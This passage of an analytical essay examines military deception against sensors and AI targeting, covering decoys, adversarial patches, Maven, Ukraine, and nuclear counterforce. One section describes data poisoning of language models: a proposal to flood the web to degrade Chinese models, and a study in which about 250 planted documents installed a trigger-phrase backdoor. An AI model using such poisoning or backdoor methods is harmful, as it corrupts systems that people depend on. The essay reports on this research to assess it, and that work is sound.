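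The British had unusually good conditions for this work. German spies could not easily reach an island, and few German reconnaissance aircraft were getting through by 1944, so the British controlled nearly everything that Germany could learn about their country. Deception was less reliable in the Mediterranean, where real German agents still operated. Even in Britain, a single agent could have ruined the deception. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* describes how Nathalie Sergueiev, code-named Treasure, came close to betraying Fortitude because British quarantine rules had separated her from her dog, which then died.

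The British fell for the same deception they were using against Germany. While they controlled the German spies in Britain, the Abwehr controlled the Allied agents in the Netherlands for several years.

### Decoys in Kosovo

Most military deception is simpler than Fortitude and aims to fool pilots and gunners rather than high commands. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its army out of Kosovo. NATO aircraft usually flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made targets harder to identify. According to an article in the US Army War College's journal War Room, Western pilots in the Balkans and the Persian Gulf in the 1990s bombed boards and bed sheets arranged to look like tanks, while missing real tanks parked beside burning tyres. A US defence official called the effectiveness of the Yugoslav decoys "one of the big surprises".

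People still dispute how many real targets NATO hit. In June 1999 the US military estimated that the bombing had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 guns and mortars. A NATO review in September lowered the tank figure to 93. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground after the war had confirmed only 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 guns. NATO and the Pentagon stood by the higher figures, arguing that the Yugoslav army had had time to remove wrecks.

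Pilots' reports tend to overstate tank losses because they include decoys and may count one tank twice. A search for wrecks tends to understate losses because it misses tanks the owner has towed away. The real number was therefore probably between 14 and 93. Decoys explain only part of the gap between the claims and the wrecks, since some bombs missed.

### How many launchers do decoys save?

Suppose a country has 10 real missile launchers and 90 decoys. An attacker has found all 100 objects and has 20 missiles that never miss. If it cannot tell launchers from decoys, it will hit 20 objects at random and destroy an average of 2 launchers.

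Suppose the attacker now has a classifier, a program that sorts the objects into probable launchers and probable decoys. It correctly flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 10% of the decoys, so 9 of the 18 flagged objects are launchers. The attacker has enough missiles for all 18 and destroys about 9 launchers.

If the country improves its decoys so that they fool the classifier 40% of the time, the classifier flags 36 decoys along with the 9 launchers. The attacker can hit only 20 of these 45 objects, and on average 4 of those 20 will be launchers. The missiles are as accurate as before and the classifier still recognises 90% of launchers, but the attack does less than half the damage.

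In general, if the classifier flags a share *t* of *R* real launchers and a share *f* of *D* decoys, an attacker with *M* missiles and more flagged objects than missiles will destroy an average of

*M* × *tR* / (*tR* + *fD*).

The table shows what happens when either side tries something else. The attacker has 20 missiles in every case.

| Situation | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Launchers destroyed |
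|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier, 90 decoys | – | – | 2 |
| Classifier, 90 simple decoys | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Classifier, 90 better decoys | 90% | 40% | 4 |
| Classifier, 360 simple decoys | 90% | 10% | 4 |
| Better decoys, and launchers disguised as decoys | 40% | 40% | 2 |
| Better decoys, and two independent sensors that must agree | 81% | 16% | 7 |

With the better decoys, a classifier that recognised every launcher would raise the number destroyed only from 4 to 4.3. One that was fooled by 20% of decoys instead of 40% would raise it to 6.7. Reducing false alarms therefore helps the attacker more than reducing missed launchers, at least while missiles are scarce.

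The country can protect its launchers equally well with 90 good decoys or 360 simple ones. It can also make the classifier useless without improving the decoys if it makes its launchers look like decoys, for example by covering them with the same cheap material.

A second sensor helps the attacker because an inflatable launcher that looks right in a photograph may give the wrong radar echo. Adding a radar reflector to the decoy removes most of that benefit. Edward Geist has proposed "fog-of-war machines" that would, among other tasks, keep many such signals consistent.

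The example leaves out several things that matter in practice. The attacker might look again after the first few strikes, or buy more missiles. The country must also move its real launchers without giving them away, because the attacker will eventually recognize decoys that never move, refuel or receive food for a crew.

### Altering what an AI system sees

Today, such a classifier would probably be a neural network, a program that learns to recognise objects from many examples. These programs can make mistakes that no person would. In one experiment, researchers printed a model turtle with a special pattern on its shell, and a program identified it as a rifle. Researchers call an input designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial attack.

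In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested whether such attacks could hide military equipment. They first worked entirely on a computer, with a simple program that classified 73% of images correctly. An attacker who knew everything about the program could alter the images to cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data could still cut its accuracy to 18% by practising on a substitute they had built. Keeping the program secret therefore protected it only slightly.

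The attacks worked much less well outdoors. The team fixed printed patterns to a Jeep, filmed it from a drone, and tested the patterns against detection programs, assuming the attacker knew every detail of how the programs worked. In digital tests, the patterns had reduced detection almost to zero. In the real footage, they could confuse the programs at low altitude, but above about 100 feet the camera could not capture them clearly enough for them to work. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a pattern able to fool aircraft at realistic distances might have to be the size of a football field.

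Video makes hiding even harder. If a pattern worked in 99% of frames, a camera taking 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that failures are spread evenly through the video. In practice, consecutive frames look alike, so a pattern might work for a minute and then fail for a minute. A vehicle that needs to stay hidden all day would still probably be identified at some point.

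Radar images gave a similar result. When the team digitally added small metal reflectors to the vehicles in a set of images, a program's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the program on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%. This resembles the German recovery from Window, but the program's owner must first notice that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues could not say how long that would take.

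In tests on sound, simple tricks reduced a program's accuracy more than a sophisticated attack did. The program, which recognised speakers, was right 82% of the time on ordinary recordings. The attack, designed to fool a different kind of speech program, reduced its accuracy to 70%. Lowering the recordings' sampling rate by a tenth, which listeners did not notice, reduced its accuracy to 32%.

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to armed forces than academic research implies, and that combining several sensors would reduce the danger further. The study appeared around 2022, and both the programs and the attacks have changed since. It left decoys for later research. The launcher example suggests that using decoys is easier than hiding vehicles, because a hidden vehicle must fool every sensor in nearly every frame, while a decoy that fools a classifier 40%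 of the time can save more than half the launchers that would otherwise be lost.

Combining sensors can also fail, even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. Zhang and colleagues describe the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had three kinds of sensor, but two of them failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The software also discarded its record of her movements each time it reclassified her.

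### False inputs and corrupted training data

A deceiver can also interfere with a system's data instead of its equipment. One way is to feed a working system false information, such as fake radio traffic or forged documents. Another, which researchers call data poisoning, is to corrupt the examples from which a system learns. The error may then affect every later decision the system makes.

In February 1942 two German battleships, the Scharnhorst and the Gneisenau, sailed through the English Channel past British coastal radar. Over the preceding weeks the Germans had increased their radar jamming so gradually that the operators got used to it and did not notice that their sets had become almost useless. The same method could work against a program that continually updates its baseline for normal data.

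In a March 2025 opinion article for C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro, who had researched information warfare for the US Defense Department, compared data poisoning with Window, the foil that overwhelmed German radar. He suggested that the United States fill the internet with misleading material to overwhelm Chinese language models that learn from it. He also proposed giving secret weapons confusing names.

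The comparison is weak. A German controller had minutes to decide which echoes were real, while an AI company can spend months filtering its data before training a model. The foil disrupted German radar, but misleading web pages would reach American models as well as Chinese ones, which is the same worry that delayed Window. De Caro's examples of confusing names also seem to undercut his argument. He notes that a search for "Tonopah" and "Goatsucker" brings up the F-117 stealth fighter, which is the aircraft a spy would be looking for. He reports no tests of these ideas.

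But the evidence is better for a more precise form of poisoning. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in a language model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. The number was roughly the same for models of four sizes, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. A deceiver may therefore not need to flood the internet. The planted behaviour was simple and harmless, and all four models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the experiment does not show whether anyone could make a military system ignore a particular kind of ship.

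A deceiver who poisons data would also find it hard to know whether the poison had worked. The Twenty Committee could read the Abwehr's messages, but few countries can expect to see an opponent's AI as clearly. Practising on a copy of the system, which was impossible with a human commander such as Rundstedt, can partly make up for this. RAND's attackers did nearly as well with a home-made copy of the target program as with the program itself, and if an opponent builds its system on a model that anyone can download, the deceiver can practise on the same model.

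### Training to deceive machines in China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats an enemy's AI as something to attack. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Singer and Graham, describes a night exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert. The Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The Blue side, using AI to help choose targets, fired at the decoys and appeared to destroy Red's artillery. Blue's guns had revealed their positions by firing, and when they began to move, the umpires stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of them.

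In the launcher example, a decoy wastes only a missile. At Zhurihe, decoys also gave Red an information advantage, because Red knew where Blue's guns were and Blue did not know that its targets were decoys.

In May 2025 the PLA's newspaper set out a theory of "counter-AI" warfare, in which an army attacks its opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data can use coatings and transmitters to make one vehicle resemble another. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how a model reaches its decisions. An army can attack computing power by bombing data centres, or by producing so much electronic noise that the computers cannot keep up. The newspaper recommended carrying out all three kinds of attack at once.

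The PLA also trains its own people to expect deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment practised telling real targets from false ones. Other articles warn commanders against relying too much on AI and recommend war games in which they must notice and overrule its bad advice. Lyle Goldstein told the *South China Morning Post* that he thought Chinese interest in anti-AI tactics had grown quickly over the previous five years.

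This is good evidence of the PLA's interests but much weaker evidence of its capabilities. The account of Zhurihe relies on the winning commander's explanation, and an army has reasons to publicise an exercise that supports the lesson it wants to teach. China is also buying the systems that such methods would defeat. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds strong Chinese demand for AI that can monitor the sea and space, and advises the United States to invest in its own deception.

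### Deception in Ukraine

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reports that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones into Ukraine almost every night along with drones that carry explosives. Ukrainian defenders must decide which ones to shoot at, and every interceptor they use on a decoy leaves one fewer for a real attack.

In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines. The speakers played recorded Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Ukraine then attacked elsewhere with dozens of armed robotic vehicles and small drones, and took a section of trench without sending any people across the line. It is hard to tell how much the voices contributed, because the Russians had never faced such an attack and might have been surprised anyway.

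The largest deception that Ryan and Singer describe worked without fooling any sensor. In the summer of 2024, Ukraine gathered troops in its Sumy region, apparently to defend it against a Russian attack, but in August those troops invaded Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine had also encouraged both Moscow and its own allies to believe that it was too weak for a large offensive. Egypt used the same method in 1973, when it persuaded Israel that Egyptian preparations for war were a routine exercise.

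A force assembled to defend a border can look almost the same as one about to cross it, so better software for recognising vehicles would not have helped the Russians much at Sumy. An AI system designed to infer intentions might have given a warning if it had detected signs such as bridging equipment or too few minefields. But if it had been trained on data from the previous year of the war, when Ukraine was mostly on the defensive, it could easily have made the same mistake as the Russian commanders.

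## Whether armed forces can still hide from AI surveillance

In the summer of 2024 the Russians could see Ukrainian troops gathering at Sumy but misjudged their purpose. Some strategists expect AI to make such surprises nearly impossible. They argue that sensors are becoming plentiful enough to watch a whole theatre of war, that AI can combine their data in time to be useful, and that modern weapons can destroy almost anything whose position is known. If so, the side with better AI will be the first to find and destroy its opponent.

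Predictions that armed forces will be unable to hide are older than AI surveillance. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, recall that around 2000 the American admiral Bill Owens thought commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Another military leader promised in the 1990s that it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth in the first quarter of the twenty-first century, which has now ended.

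To destroy a vehicle, an army must detect it, recognise it in time and hit it, and the success rates of these steps multiply. If sensors cover 80% of an opponent's vehicles, software recognises 70% of those in time, and weapons destroy half of the ones recognised, the opponent loses 28% of its vehicles. Perfect software would raise the losses only to 40%, because the sensors would still miss some vehicles and the weapons would still fail half the time.

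### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that sensors have become plentiful. The two sides launch thousands of drones a day at each other along a 1,200 km front, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026). *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that neither army can gather a large force near the front without exposing it to destruction. General Bruno Baratz, head of the French Army's Future Combat Command, told Ruitenberg that there was a "zone of death" along the front line and compared the stalemate to the First World War.

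This supports the claim about sensors but not the conclusion, because both armies can see the battlefield and neither has destroyed the other. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that if the war continues, it will become a "war of operating systems" within three to five years, and that the side whose system has more data and interprets it better will win. Tsvok has reason to be optimistic, since his job is to build such a system. People still fly most of the drones, and so far the front has become visible mainly because cameras and aircraft are cheap.

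Drones also watch the front much more closely than the country behind it, because small ones can fly only some tens of kilometres. Further back, armies depend on satellites, which pass over a place at intervals, and on larger drones, which air defences can shoot down. In 2024, Scharre pointed out in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones in Ukraine were useless without a radio link to their operators, and that both sides were jamming those links. Both sides have since flown many drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect.

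### Maven and the war in Iran

The best-documented use of AI in targeting is the American Maven Smart System, made mainly by the software company Palantir, which shows many kinds of intelligence on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, image-recognition programs mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video with a yellow box. An analyst checks the label, and the software then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

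Much of the gain comes from assembling the data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the original cell had more than 2,000. An unnamed official said that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026.

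On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. AI also helped aircrews avoid attack. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes the head of Air Force special operations as saying that AI had cut the time for a threat warning to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

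These figures are good evidence that AI speeds up the handling of targets, but weaker evidence that it finds things an opponent is trying to hide. The White House count, which the Arms Control Association gives in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, includes 1,450 industrial targets, such as factories, which cannot be moved to avoid detection. It also includes 1,500 air defence targets, some of which could have been hard to find, but it does not separate mobile launchers from fixed sites. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on how well Maven had worked in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

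According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the American commander had reportedly told Washington by July that his target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Some of the weapons used in these attacks were presumably missing from the list, or were on it but out of reach underground. Others may be new, since Iran has had months to build more. In any case, the United States had far better AI and had carried out thousands of successful strikes, but it had not found and destroyed everything that mattered.

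Speed did not correct old information either. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The building had once been part of a military complex. American officials have confirmed to reporters that US forces were involved, and reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. A system that combines 179 sources can still pass on an error in one of them, and at 1,000 targets a day people have little time to notice it.

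### What faster software can and cannot do

Knowing a target's position helps an attacker only until the target moves. Suppose a missile launcher is equally likely to drive off in any given minute and stays in one place for an hour on average. Analysts need 30 minutes to identify it, and a missile needs another 10 to arrive. Now suppose AI cuts the identification time to a few seconds. The table shows the chance that the launcher is still there when the missile lands.

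| Launcher's average stay | Without AI (40 minutes) | With AI (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 51% | 85% |
| 15 minutes | 7% | 51% |

The launcher's crew can cancel the AI's entire benefit by moving four times as often. Software cannot shorten the attacker's delay much further, because nearly all of what remains is the missile's flight time. But frequent moves use fuel and tire the crew, and a vehicle on a road is easier to see than one under a net. Moving also gives little protection if a drone can stay overhead and follow the launcher, or carries a warhead itself. This is usual close to the front in Ukraine, and largely explains why that area is so deadly.

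The attacker must also get a weapon to the target. American and Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Iran's air defence early in the war and then flew over the country with little opposition. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has managed this, so each can see many things deep in the other's territory that it cannot hit.

### The pause in American intelligence

In March 2025 Ukraine lost some of its best information for about a week. After Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House on 28 February, the United States suspended military aid and, by 5 March, had stopped sharing intelligence. It also cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US government had bought. Sharing resumed on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

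Like the Ultra blackout of 1942, the pause shut off an intelligence source in the middle of a campaign. Ukraine still held part of Russia's Kursk region, which it had invaded the previous August. Russian troops attacked there on 8 March, some crawling through a disused gas pipeline, and by 13 March they had retaken Sudzha, the main town. Ukrainian officers told reporters that during the pause they had less warning of Russian aircraft taking off and fewer coordinates for their long-range rockets.

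Ukraine had already lost well over half of the ground it had taken in Kursk before the pause began, so the pause alone does not explain the defeat. Russian drones had been attacking lorries on the main supply road for weeks. The pipeline attack needed long preparation, so Russia must have planned it before the pause. Elsewhere, the front moved little during the pause. The pause in weapons deliveries may also have contributed to the defeat, but probably not much, because an army rarely notices a week's missing deliveries within the same week.

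It is fair to attribute the loss of warnings and coordinates to the pause. The pause may also have made the retreat from Kursk faster and bloodier, but nobody outside the two armies can say by how much. A week is too short to measure the value of the intelligence. Ukraine could still use old coordinates for fixed targets such as bridges and depots, and it still had its own drones and help from European allies. Historians struggle to measure the effect of even the Ultra blackout, which lasted ten months. The two cases also differ in that Russia could learn from the newspapers that Ukraine had lost its source, while Dönitz did not know when Bletchley could read his messages.

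The pause did show that a military with access to many sensors may not control them. For some purposes, Ukraine's view of the battlefield depended on the US government's decision to share data, and AI could not have replaced that data once it stopped arriving.

### How Ukraine surprised Russia in Kursk

The invasion of Kursk on 6 August 2024 suggests that surprise is still possible. Ukraine sent several thousand troops with armoured vehicles across a border that Russian drones and satellites could observe, and within two weeks it had taken about 1,000 square kilometres.

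Ukraine disguised the build-up as a defence of Sumy, as Ryan and Singer describe, and also kept the plan to a very small group. It did not tell its allies in advance, and many soldiers learned where they were going only in the last few days. Units arrived in parts and sheltered in woods and villages. When the attack began, Ukrainian jammers disrupted Russian radios and drones, so the Russians could not follow it properly.

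Germany used these methods before the Ardennes offensive, and Russia made much the same mistakes as the Allies did then. Papers that Ukrainian troops captured in Kursk record Russian warnings, months earlier, of a possible thrust towards Sudzha. The Russian army had collected some of the right information but had not acted on it. Software that combined the reports might have made the warning stronger, but a commander who thought Ukraine too weak to attack would still have had to believe it.

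Defenders of the transparency argument can reasonably reply that Kursk is a poor test of what the best system would detect, because Russia had fewer good satellites than the United States and nothing known to be as capable as Maven. American officials said that Ukraine had not told them of the plan, but nobody has published what American analysts had worked out for themselves.

The months after Ukraine's attack on Kursk support the transparency argument better than the attack itself. Ukraine had to keep its plan secret for only a few weeks, but once its troops were in Kursk, lorries had to bring them food, fuel and ammunition every day for seven months, mostly along one road. Russian drone crews learned to watch that road and made it almost unusable.

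### The attack on the Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at four Russian air bases with 117 small drones. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The SBU had spent about eighteen months smuggling the drones into Russia and hiding them under the roofs of wooden cabins. It loaded the cabins onto lorries, whose drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. Near the bases the roofs opened by remote control, and pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10 of them.

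The bombers illustrate the transparency argument well. They were large, stood in the open at known bases, and appeared in photographs that anyone could buy. Ukraine found them easily and struck them with cheap weapons.

Russia did not find the Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries carrying wooden cabins, because the lorries looked like any others. Suppose five such lorries are among 100,000 on the roads, and a program watching traffic cameras flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It will flag four of the five, along with about 1,000 innocent lorries. Ordinary traffic serves as free decoys for the attacker. Police on high alert could search all the flagged lorries, but Russia had no particular reason to be on alert that week. The program's developers would also need to know what a dangerous lorry looked like, and there had been no earlier attack of this kind to learn from.

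The preparations would be easier for AI to detect than the lorries. Over eighteen months the SBU had to rent premises, buy vehicles, hire drivers and use phones, all of which leave records. A state that collects all such records might notice a pattern, although most new haulage businesses would produce much the same one.

### Fog-of-war machines

Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, argued in 2019 that AI might help armed forces hide more than it helps their opponents find them. They wrote their article for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had asked for ideas about how AI would affect war. The article proposed "fog of war machines", automated planners that would make an opponent's picture of the battlefield worse.

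Geist and Blumenthal suggested that an army could fake the radar echoes or radio signals of its own equipment with a generative adversarial network, a type of program that researchers were then using to create realistic pictures of imaginary people. One half of the program makes fakes and the other half tries to detect them. Each improves by competing with the other, until the fakes are very good.

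A fog-of-war machine can work by confusing the opponent, without making them believe anything in particular. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated picture that looks at first like a room full of objects, though no one can name any of them. They imagine an army using decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real vehicles to produce the same effect on a battlefield, so that neither software nor people could make sense of the data. Because detecting fakes requires genuine examples for comparison, the army would also add false features to its real signals.

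They gave two main reasons why the hider should have the advantage. The hider knows exactly where its own forces are and what they look like to a sensor, while the finder must learn this from incomplete and possibly false data. And any method of combining data rests on assumptions, so if those are wrong, even a superintelligent AI will reach wrong conclusions. Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, Geist thinks total awareness is out of reach because reasoning under uncertainty is difficult.

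The first reason is weakened by the finder's own private knowledge, since the hider usually doesn't know how the finder's software interprets a signal. A generative network learns to fool the detector it trains against, which may differ from the finder's. Each side can learn more about the other, the hider by watching which decoys the finder shoots at and the finder by examining what it has hit.

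### RAND's study of hiding and finding

In January 2026 RAND published a broader study, Burdette and colleagues' *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. It divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It examines how each would change if human brainpower were no longer scarce. Its results, which it describes as preliminary, come from reasoning, history and simple models. It did not test any system for hiding or finding.

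According to the summary in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, sensor fusion, which combines reports from many sensors, is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method for solving it that is always both exact and fast. More computing power therefore cannot guarantee an answer in time. In addition, no AI, however intelligent, can analyse information it does not have.

Direction finding is a simple example. If two listening stations each take bearings on two similar transmitters, the four lines cross at four points, but only two of those points have a transmitter. With ten transmitters there are 100 crossings, and 90 are empty. If the army adds ten decoy transmitters, the number of signals doubles but the number of crossings to check quadruples to 400, and only ten of them are real units.

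A third station would rule out most of the false crossings, because three lines seldom meet by accident. Some would survive because bearings are never exact, and the third set of reports makes matching much harder. Fast exact methods exist for matching two sets, but nobody knows one that always works for three or more. With ten signals, there are about 13 trillion ways to match three sets.

As in chess, approximate methods can often get around this limit. They do well when targets are far apart or their signals differ. Geist and Blumenthal conceded in 2019 that such methods worked fairly well where there was little noise or clutter, but said they got worse quickly in harder conditions. In practice, hiding therefore depends on whether a force has the resources to keep conditions hard.

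The fog-of-war machine described in the RAND study would direct decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops while satellites are out of view. It would sometimes deliberately show real forces to add to the confusion. Burdette and colleagues conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mission command means that senior officers set the goal and leave the method to local units. The study is not independent support for Geist's idea, because Geist was one of its seven authors.

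### The cost of staying hidden

Deception on a small scale can take very few resources. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a night in January 2025 at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk. The Ukrainians did not know whether they still held a trench that their men were to occupy the next day. Maurin knew the Russians were listening, so he pretended to be in the trench and radioed for help. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner, and the Ukrainians learned who held the trench.

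The value of larger deceptions depends on how the enemy responds. Maurin reports that Russia's decoy drones cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western missile able to shoot one down costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine responded with a $2,500 interceptor drone, so an $8,000 decoy that uses up one of these instead of a missile costs Russia more than it costs Ukraine.

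On land, a false force's supply traffic is often harder to fake than its vehicles. To make three gun batteries look equally real when only one is, an army must send supply lorries to all three, and it usually has none to spare. It could instead hide its real supply traffic, but the road into Kursk shows how difficult that is under constant observation. Baratz also told Ruitenberg that software for analysing images in many wavelengths was beginning to reveal what lay under trees, which would remove the most common hiding place.

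Maurin expects a new false signal to work best when the enemy first encounters it, and to fail once the enemy's software has learned from confirmed examples. Suppose an army needs four weeks to develop each new decoy and starts on the next as soon as one enters service. If the enemy takes six weeks to recognise a decoy, the army always has one that works. If AI cuts that to two weeks, the army has a working decoy only half the time. AI might also shorten the army's development time, so the result depends on whether it speeds up developing decoys or recognising them more.

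Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, explicitly presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal rather than an observation. Most claims on both sides are likewise proposals. Nobody has publicly shown a complete fog-of-war machine working against a system like Maven in war. Geist and Blumenthal also admitted that deception can divert attacks from a force but does not protect it from attacks that hit.

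### How to tell which side is gaining

The share of strikes that destroyed what the attacker thought it was hitting is a better measure of whether armed forces can still hide than the number of targets struck. That number rises whether the attacker is hitting launchers, decoys or empty buildings. A count of wrecks on the ground in Iran or Ukraine, like the one after the war in Kosovo, would help estimate the share, particularly if it separated fixed targets from mobile ones. If AI were helping attackers find targets, the share should rise for mobile targets even while the opponent was using more decoys.

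Another useful measure would be how long a force survives after revealing its position, as a gun does by firing and a headquarters does by transmitting. If guns last half as long after firing as they did a year earlier, they have probably become easier to find, provided the attacker has not simply bought more drones.

Surprise attacks are harder to interpret. If armies keep assembling several thousand troops near a watched border without the defender reacting, as Ukraine did in 2024, hiding is still possible. But a decade without such an attack might mean only that nobody tried one. It would help to know how many attacks armies cancelled because they expected to be seen, but armies seldom publish this.

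Armies' purchases are even weaker evidence of whether they can still hide. The French 7th Armoured Brigade displayed inflatable howitzers in September 2026, and *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for the US Army's uncrewed vehicles. But armies are also spending heavily on surveillance, so they evidently expect both deception and surveillance to be useful.

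The most direct test would be an exercise in which one team hides a brigade in a large training area and another searches for it, while umpires record where everything is. The organisers could run it four times, once for each combination of teams with and without AI. If the searchers found 50% of the vehicles when neither team had AI and 35% when both did, AI would have helped the hiders more. The weather or a clever commander could also explain the gap, so the organisers would need to repeat the runs with different teams and ground. They would also have to make the hidden brigade supply itself for several weeks, because a brigade hiding only for a weekend would not face the supply problem that defeated Ukraine's force in Kursk.

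## Whether better information could disarm a nuclear power

Finding half of a hidden brigade would be a good result, but finding half of an opponent's nuclear weapons would be far too little, because the rest could still destroy the finder's cities. Nuclear powers therefore try to keep a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. This is meant to deter a disarming strike, an attack intended to destroy their weapons before they can use them.

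Much of a second-strike force survives by hiding. Submarines carry missiles under the sea for weeks at a time, and heavy vehicles move others between forests and tunnels. The boldest claim about an AI information advantage is that it could let a state find all of these missiles.

### The claim and what it would change

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that better sensors and analysis could locate mobile missile launchers and "even the quietest current nuclear submarines". He thought that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons without suffering many casualties itself. Part of his argument relied on weapons rather than information, such as swarms of mouse-sized drones that would sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors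 built by robot factories for every missile an opponent had.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present the same possibility as a danger. They warn that AI could produce a "transparent ocean" and pinpoint mobile launchers, and that this prospect could tempt states to attack first.

The argument that better information could disarm a nuclear power predates modern AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was already making nuclear weapons harder to hide and protect. States have traditionally protected these weapons by concealing them or keeping them in hardened shelters. In a talk at King's College London, Lieber described how accurate missiles had made shelters less effective and a "revolution in remote sensing" had weakened concealment. Lieber and Press recommended that the United States improve its ability to destroy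 other countries' nuclear weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

If better information could disarm a nuclear power, it would undo the main political effect of nuclear weapons. Fearon illustrates that effect in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues with North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If a country could reliably disarm its opponents, military strength would again decide the outcome.

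### How good the information would have to be

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is that probability raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
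| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Destroying 95 of an opponent's 100 launchers would be a triumph in a conventional war, but in a nuclear war the attacker would have to expect retaliation from the other five. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need to reduce the chance of missing each one to about 1 in 10,000.

The 95% is also hard to reach, because several things must go right for each launcher. An attacker who finds 99% of launchers, has a 98% chance that each is still there when the weapon arrives, and has weapons that work 98% of the time will destroy 95%. If the attacker fires two weapons at each launcher, both will rarely fail, but the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises only to about 5%, because extra weapons cannot make up for launchers that the attacker has not found or that have moved.

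Smaller arsenals are much easier to destroy. If a country has ten launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each one has a 60% chance of destroying them all. A disarming strike is therefore a more realistic threat to North Korea than to Russia.

Missile defence would also help the attacker. If each launcher carries one missile and the defence stops nine out of ten missiles, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has a 90% chance of suffering no retaliation, compared with 37% without the defence. Neither sensors nor interceptors have to be perfect if both are very good, which is why Aschenbrenner discusses them together.

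### When failures are connected

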